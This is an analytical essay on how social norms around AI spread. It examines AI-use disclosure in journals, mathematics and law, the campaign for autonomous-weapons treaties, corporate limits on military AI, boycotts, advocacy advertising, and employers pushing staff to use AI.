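In theory, journals can punish authors who don't disclose their use of AI. In August 2025, COPE made undisclosed AI involvement a ground for retracting a paper, according to Sneha Nair, writing for Enago, a company that sells editing services to researchers. But editors can rarely prove that an author used AI. Word counts like Cokyasar's can show a trend across thousands of articles but can't identify individual authors who used it, and detection programs often mistake the work of non-native writers for AI output. Most authors therefore have a close to zero chance of being caught.

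### Mathematics

Disclosing AI use has become common in mathematics. By late November 2026, about half of new papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). The change was fast. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) dates the turning point to the summer of 2025, when AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and mathematicians who had dismissed them began experimenting with them.

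The one-half figure is a share of papers, and mathematicians who use AI may write more papers than those who don't. If 40 out of 100 mathematicians disclosed AI use and wrote three papers each while the others wrote two each, half of all papers would include a disclosure. Even so, the rate is more than ten times the one Cokyasar found in engineering a year earlier.

Mathematicians have also organised publicly around AI. The Leiden Declaration, which appeared around the start of June 2026 and has thousands of signatures, reserves authorship for humans. Leila Sloman reported in Scientific American that the International Mathematical Union planned to endorse it. In September, 25 Fields Medallists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but argued that companies harm the subject by treating famous problems as benchmarks, because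 the purpose of solving them is to gain understanding.

The declarations probably did not create the habit of disclosure. Days before the Leiden Declaration, Computational Complexity (2026), a blog co-written by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, discussed who should be listed as an author on a paper that relied on AI. The post took it as obvious that researchers should disclose what the model did, and raised questions only about credit. In one example, a co-author had been pasting his colleague's emails into ChatGPT and sending back the replies. According to the post, he should be removed as an author, but it would feel strange for the colleague to be the sole author.

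The dispute over the Leiden Declaration was also about credit. In Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, the mathematician Michael Harris describes colleagues who refused to sign because they thought an AI system that produces a valid proof can sometimes deserve authorship. Harris sees the declaration's insistence on human authors as a political position, not a consequence of what "author" means. Companies also differ in practice. OpenAI signs its papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author. Both sides of the authorship dispute want readers to know when AI contributed.

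One blog post is weak evidence of what a whole profession thought, and the declarations may have spread the habit to mathematicians who had not considered it. But the declarations fit the pattern Andrighetto and Vriens describe, in which an intervention is itself a product of changing attitudes. A count of disclosures from May 2026 would help show how much the declarations could still have changed.

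The nature of mathematical work is a more likely cause. Readers can check a proof line by line, and increasingly with a computer, so learning that AI found it gives them little reason to doubt it, whereas readers of an engineering paper have to trust the author about measurements they never saw. AI may also contribute the central idea of a mathematical paper, and hiding that would mean claiming a discovery the author didn't make. Finally, AI companies heavily publicized famous results by AI, which made using it look ambitious rather than lazy. Nobody seems to have tested which of these mattered most.

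Honesty about AI use has not solved journals' practical problems. Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever* describes editorial boards that are overwhelmed by AI-written papers and still deciding how to assess them.

### Law

Lawyers face a stricter test, because a court filing cites earlier cases that anyone can look up. In 2023, two New York lawyers suing the airline Avianca relied on six cases that ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers could not find them. Judge Kevin Castel fined the two and their firm $5,000 and made them write to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. He punished them for failing to check the cases and then standing by them when the court asked questions, not for using AI, and he indicated that an early confession would have made a difference.

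In July 2024 the American Bar Association issued guidance telling lawyers to understand the limits of the AI tools they use, verify the output as far as the task requires and protect clients' confidential information. They do not have to tell a client about every use of AI, but they must if the client asks or if the output will influence an important decision. Some judges wanted stricter rules. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a human had checked what it drafted. The federal appeals court above him proposed a similar rule but dropped it in 2024, after lawyers objected that existing rules already made them responsible for accuracy.

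The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions involving AI-fabricated material. It held about 120 cases in May 2025 and more than 700 by the end of that year. Many involved people without a lawyer, who have no law licence at risk. Judges have also become harsher. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case, reasoning that fines and embarrassment had not stopped others from submitting such material.

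After two years of well-publicised penalties, many people still did not check their citations. The growing count does not prove that penalties fail, though. Many more people were using AI to write filings by the end of 2025, and the database cannot include the lawyers who checked their citations because they had read about somebody else's fine. Nobody knows what share of AI-assisted filings contain an invented case.

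### Detection and the cost of honesty

The three professions enforce different parts of the same norm.

| | Most academic journals | Mathematics | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can detect undisclosed use | Almost nobody, for a single paper | Often nobody, but readers can check the proof | The other side and the judge, if a citation is false |
| Cost of admitting use | Doubts about effort, competence and sometimes language | Less credit for the result | Clients may trust the lawyer less or question the bill |
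| Cost of exposure | Retraction, in theory | Reputation for taking false credit | Fines, public rebuke, removal from the case |

Courts punish lawyers for failing to check AI's output, and they usually learn that a lawyer used AI only when errors get through. A lawyer who uses AI carefully and tells nobody therefore runs almost no risk of punishment. A judge mainly needs to know that the cited cases exist and are described accurately, so undisclosed use is less troubling than it may seem. A rule requiring lawyers to certify that they have read every case they cite would cover both cases invented by AI and ordinary carelessness, without making them disclose AI use.

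Journals have the harder task, because their readers often cannot check the work and need to know how the author did it. Harsher penalties for not disclosing AI use would achieve little while the chance of being caught is near zero, and they would fall most heavily on authors whom detection programs wrongly accuse. Making it less risky to be honest is more promising. Mohapatra and Pruthi propose a standard form on which every author states whether AI generated data, developed theories or proposed hypotheses, with polishing left optional. An author who ticks a box that everyone must answer reveals less about herself than one who volunteers the information. A form cannot stop people from lying, and the 95 identical statements show that authors can satisfy a requirement without informing anybody. But it would at least cover the uses that readers care about.

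## Institutions and the use of AI

Companies and governments also pay attention to what their peers do and condemn. An army that uses a weapon most others have renounced may embarrass its allies, and a company that turns down a contract may see a rival take it. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), the usual account of how norms spread between states, divides a norm's life into emergence, cascade and internalisation.

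### From emergence to internalisation

During emergence, norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments to adopt a new standard, usually with an organisation's support. After the battle of Solferino in 1859, the Geneva banker Henry Dunant helped found what became the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to convince commanders not to treat captured medical staff as spoils of war. Once enough governments have adopted a norm, it reaches a tipping point and a cascade begins. Other governments then join quickly, even where few of their citizens are asking for it, because they want to look legitimate, belong and be well thought of. At internalisation, people stop arguing about the norm, just as few people today debate whether women should vote.

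Women's suffrage spread slowly at first. Twenty states had given women the vote by 1930, 82 years after the Seneca Falls convention, and about 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively suggest that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before about a third of all states have adopted it. Their evidence, like Sunstein's examples of cascades, comes mainly from norms that succeeded. Their tipping point also differs from the one in the naming game, because campaigners and leading states keep promoting the norm after that point, with praise, criticism and sometimes sanctions.

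The ban on anti-personnel landmines spread much faster. By May 1997 about 60 states, roughly a third, supported it. France and Britain, which both made mines, began supporting it in the middle of the year, and in December more than 120 states signed a treaty. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm would achieve much less without it, so the support of two producers probably mattered more than that of countries with no mines. The United States was also a critical state and refused to sign, but the norm spread anyway.

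American officials said they needed landmines to defend South Korea. Finnemore and Sikkink treat this explanation as evidence that a norm against landmines existed, since a government has no reason to justify something nobody condemns. This test can detect a norm before behaviour changes.

A cascade can also reverse. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty, citing the Russian military threat. They had kept to the ban for over a decade but seem never to have fully internalised it.

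### The campaign against autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. In April 2013 a group of charities launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Some of the campaign's founders had worked on the landmine ban. A year later, governments began discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that now has 128 members.

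The UN General Assembly has also passed a resolution on these weapons every year since 2023. States vote first in a committee on disarmament and then in the full Assembly. The figures below come from Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), Human Rights Watch (2024), the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), and Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026), published by the advocacy group Lex International.

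| Vote | What the resolution did | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee, November 2023 | Stressed an urgent need to address the weapons | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| Assembly, December 2024 | Created a new forum for discussing them | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| Committee, November 2025 | Asked for the elements of an agreement, with a view to negotiations | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| Assembly, December 2025 | Adopted the 2025 resolution | 164 | 6 | 7 |
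| Committee, October 2026 | Asked for negotiations | 163 | 5 | 9 |

Between 90% and 93% of participating states voted in favor each time, so support did not rise as it would in a cascade. The gap between the two 2025 votes was also as large as most of the differences between years. The campaigners' real progress was in the text, which became more demanding without losing votes.

A government risks little by voting for a non-binding resolution. Only the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against one in October 2026. Three weeks later, two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey were also resisting binding rules, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

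### The Geneva talks of November 2026

In September, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes this as a first step towards talks on a treaty. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, then proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft in 2027. The members of the weapons convention met in Geneva from 16 November to decide.

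Countries at the UN talks on AI weapons decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Russia held up formal negotiations all week, and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. At 4:30 on Saturday morning, delegates agreed to "elaborate" an instrument, but the decision does not mention a legally binding one. A group of experts will report in 2028. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted treaty negotiations to begin in 2026. The UN's head of disarmament called the result a significant achievement but accepted that people could see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

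Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement on autonomous weapons (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). That is about half of the UN's members, well past the third that Finnemore and Sikkink associate with a norm cascade, but no cascade has followed.

One reason is that most of the states that are critical for this norm oppose it. The land mine campaign also faced American, Russian and Chinese opposition, but it had won over France and Britain. This time Britain is among the countries resisting, and France has proposed a partly binding document. The 98 have also agreed on less than the 60 had in 1997, because they want rules whose content they have yet to settle, while the 60 wanted to ban a particular weapon.

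It is also hard to see when somebody breaks such a rule. A land mine leaves a crater and a victim, but a drone whose operator approved the strike looks much like one that chose the target itself, and only the army that launched it has the records. As with children's use of chatbots, a norm is harder to spread when outsiders cannot tell who is following it.

Campaigners could leave the consensus forum, as the campaigners against land mines did. Talks on land mines under the same convention produced only partial restrictions, and Canada then invited willing states to write their own treaty. The political scientist Margarita Petrova studied that treaty and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. She argues that such norms can take off partly because great powers oppose them, provided that charities and a few leading states push for them. If she is right, 98 supporters are more than enough to begin.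 But armies could give up mines without losing much, which may not be true of autonomous drones.

### What Washington and Beijing said

On 20 November, while delegates in Geneva were still arguing, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement between Presidents Trump and Xi. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he said that humans should always be involved in any military decision AI makes, and also that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved. The second version is far weaker, because a general could order an offensive and leave every later choice of target to machines.

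Only the American side has described the agreement in these terms. Voice of America reported in November 2026 that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that, in China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

Xi had already made a narrower promise with President Biden. In November 2024 they agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A year later the General Assembly demanded human control over nuclear command systems, according to a United Nations summary. At the same time it also voted 167 to five for a resolution on military AI in general, with the United States and Russia among those against.

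By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, even a vague statement is some evidence of a norm, because neither president would need to promise human control if nobody expected it. I think the loose idea that humans should stay in charge has already spread widely, probably because it commits nobody to anything definite, while the norm that states should accept binding limits is still emerging. For that norm, the best evidence of a cascade would be a country that makes many armed drones, such as Turkey, accepting limits without much pressure at home. Governments would also start to deny or excuse their use of autonomous weapons, which they now advertise. In October, for example, the Pentagon set up a command with "Autonomous Warfare" in its name.

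### Google's pledge

Companies can adopt norms of their own, sometimes under pressure from staff. In 2017 Google began work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The following spring about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract, and a week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms.

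The letter probably worked because Google's engineers were hard to replace and because a public list of names showed each of them how many colleagues felt the same. In October 2018 Google also withdrew from the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, but also that it lacked the certifications for part of the job, so the pledge may not have been decisive.

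The pledge did not spread to the rest of the industry. Other contractors took over the work on Maven. Microsoft kept its contract to supply headsets for soldiers after employees wrote a similar letter in February 2019. When Google staff held sit-ins in 2024 against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, Google dismissed about 50 of them.

In February 2025 Google removed the commitments on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and his colleague James Manyika justified the change by saying that countries were competing globally for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Their argument suggests that Google's leaders could now present building AI for an army as a duty, although in 2018 it had looked like a betrayal of the company's values.

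A company that is alone in refusing military work is like the pioneers in Andreoni and colleagues' colour game, who mostly lost money by switching first. Google gave up contracts and its rivals took them, so the Pentagon got the technology anyway. Google had also written its pledge itself and could delete it, and no outside body could enforce it. Finnemore and Sikkink think that most norms need specific rules and organisations behind them before they can spread, partly because these settle what counts as a violation.

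### Staff letters and boycotts in 2026

A year later another company tried to keep similar limits on how its AI was used. In February 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic, whose models it used on classified networks, to accept any lawful use of them. Anthropic refused to drop its exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and declared the company a risk to the military supply chain.

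Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their employers to keep to the same limits. They described almost exactly a coordination problem. They argued that the government was relying on each company's fear that another would give in, and that this could work only while nobody knew where the others stood. The letter was meant to supply that knowledge, much as the poll did in the colour game.

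The companies did not stay united. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the Pentagon's deadline. In April 2026, several hundred Google employees asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work, and press reports the same week said that Google had agreed to do it. Staff letters had stopped one contract in 2018, when Google had little military business to lose, but they seem to have stopped none in 2026.

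Customers also reacted. A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, and its organisers soon claimed 1.5 million participants. Sensor Tower, a company that tracks apps, estimated that Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on 28 February, the day after the agreement, as on the day before. Anthropic's Claude rose to the top of Apple's list of free apps in the United States.

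These numbers are less impressive than they look. Sensor Tower's figure compares one day with another and does not measure how many people left. OpenAI had about 900 million weekly users at the time, so even if all 1.5 million participants had stopped using ChatGPT, the loss would have been about one user in 600. Some people may have downloaded Claude simply because it was in the news. I know of no study that tracked whether those who left came back.

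Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had looked opportunistic and sloppy, and the company added wording against the deliberate surveillance of Americans but kept the contract. Criticism from its own staff and the press coincided with the boycott, so nobody can say which of them produced the new wording.

The result is fairly typical of boycotts. The sociologist Brayden King found that companies made some concession in roughly a quarter of the American boycotts he studied, all of which had received national news coverage. Damage to reputation seemed to matter more than lost sales. A boycott therefore needs to stay in the news, which is difficult when what it opposes is secret. Customers knew that OpenAI had signed an agreement, but they cannot see how the Pentagon uses the model.

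### Advertising against unregulated AI

In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, launched an $8 million advertising campaign called Protect What's Human. In *'Protect what's human'*, Combs describes two of the campaign's 60-second films. In one, a narrator asks whether the next generation will grow up with the friends, teachers and first dates that shaped their parents, and says that machines cannot raise children. The other presents the country as built by American hands and ends with a call to protect what is human and regulate AI. Megan Garcia, who sued Character.AI after her son's death, endorsed the campaign.

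The films include little about how viewers should use AI themselves. They mainly call for regulation, so a fall in chatbot use would be the wrong measure of success. Publicity about drunk driving seems to have worked mostly by getting laws passed, and this campaign aims for the same result.

There seems to be no published evaluation of the campaign, but its budget gives some reason to doubt that it had much effect. Spread evenly over the United States, the $8 million would come to a little over two cents per resident. In the seat belt campaigns of May 2002, when two cents bought more, advertising on that scale was associated with only small gains, even with police writing tickets. The institute could have tested the films' effect at little extra cost by showing them in some television markets and not in others, then polling both. Researchers were able to make a similar comparison for "truth"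 because its coverage happened to vary between markets.

Opponents of AI regulation object that this kind of spending creates a norm instead of revealing one. A viewer who keeps seeing such films may conclude that most of her neighbours are worried, when she has learned only that a well-funded organisation is. The institute also received a single gift of cryptocurrency worth several hundred million dollars in 2021, so its resources do not come from small donations.

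The institute's defenders can answer that the public was already worried about AI. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and one in ten was more excited than concerned. The defenders can also point out that investors and executives in the AI industry launched a political fund in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favour strict rules.

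Finnemore and Sikkink would reject the contrast, because they argue that someone always builds a norm. Dunant did, and so did the Harvard staff who brought the designated driver to American television with donated airtime. It makes more sense to ask whether a campaign tells people the truth about what others think. A poll can mislead people about this, whereas an advertisement for regulation only gives viewers an argument to accept or reject. Løvold reports that the institute also paid for a survey in which 94% of British respondents supported an international treaty to control AI weapons. It is easy to agree to that without a view on what the treaty should forbid. A few years earlier, about 61% of respondents to an Ipsos poll in 28 countries, also commissioned by campaigners, opposed fully autonomous weapons. The countries and questions differ, so the figures are not directly comparable,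 but a campaigner who quoted only the 94% would exaggerate how settled the norm is.

The institute passes only some of the tests that tobacco companies' youth campaigns failed. It chose its own message and loses nothing if that message succeeds, but outsiders have no good way to measure the message's effect.

### Campaigns for AI use at work

Much larger organisations are promoting AI use instead. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff that using AI was now a basic expectation and would count in their performance reviews. Teams had to show why AI could not do the work before they could hire. In August 2025 the Chinese government set a target for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Britain plans to train millions of workers to use AI. Some of the same governments and school systems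 restrict children's use of AI, as New York and Los Angeles do in class.

Employers use many of the same methods as norm campaigns. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that began as a British government unit, advises managers in its guide *AI & Human Behaviour* to tell staff that others have used AI and benefited. It also suggests that supervisors encourage AI use, that well-connected enthusiasts act as champions, and that people publicly announce which tasks they will use AI for.

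The guide's evidence is thin. In one experiment, people were much more willing to use an algorithm to forecast share prices after hearing that most others did. In a pilot in hospital emergency departments, doctors' use of an AI tool that supports clinical decisions rose from 21% to 39% after the designers added several nudges, including one that compared each doctor with their peers. Because the nudges were introduced together, the pilot did not isolate the effect of the comparison.

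Making an AI tool easy to find may matter as much as what other people do. In an experiment by the Behavioural Insights Team, people looked for answers on British government web pages without being told anything about other users. When a chatbot filled the whole page, 53% of participants sent it a message, compared with 26% to 31% when it sat in a smaller box in the corner.

The best field evidence on employers comes from Denmark, where the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that AI was likely to affect, such as accounting, teaching and programming. Among workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use, 83% had used chatbots for work, compared with 47% of those whose employers did not. The gap in use between men and women was also smaller where employers encouraged it.

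A difference of 36 points is very large, but the employers were not chosen at random. Those who encourage AI probably have work that suits it and staff who already like it. Encouragement often came with training or a chatbot paid for by the company, so the figure does not measure the effect of approval alone. Gallegos's trial in Chile assigned its messages at random and raised the use of a course assistant by 11 points, which is probably a better guide to the effect of a message alone.

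In earlier work, Humlum and Vestergaard also tested information without employer encouragement by telling a random group of workers how much time experts thought ChatGPT could save in their jobs. The workers changed their beliefs and said they intended to use it more, but their use did not rise. Many had said that restrictions at work or a lack of training held them back. Employers can remove those obstacles, which may be why their encouragement seems to have a much stronger effect than information from researchers.

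Pressure can also make people resist AI. The Behavioural Insights Team warns that this happens when they feel that somebody has imposed it on them, and thinks "do or die" language makes it worse. It cites research in which 11% to 39% of participants opposed AI, depending on the study and the use. For three of the four uses, the objections were moral, and opponents said proof of benefit would not change their minds. A message that most colleagues now use AI might backfire with such people, as Opower's reports did with some conservative households.

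An employer's rule requiring AI might reduce the penalty for using it in a way that disclosure by individuals cannot. Freelancers in Almog's study relied less on AI when somebody could see them using it, because they feared looking less able. If everybody has to use AI, nobody can tell from its use who is lazy. Nobody seems to have tested whether a mandate has this effect.

Staff can also meet targets for AI use without doing anything useful. In spring 2026 the press reported that employees at Meta and other technology companies were running AI on needless tasks to climb internal rankings of AI use. The same caution applies to the Danish figures, because Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey to official records and found almost no effect of chatbots on workers' earnings or hours up to the end of 2024, even in workplaces where employers encouraged their use.
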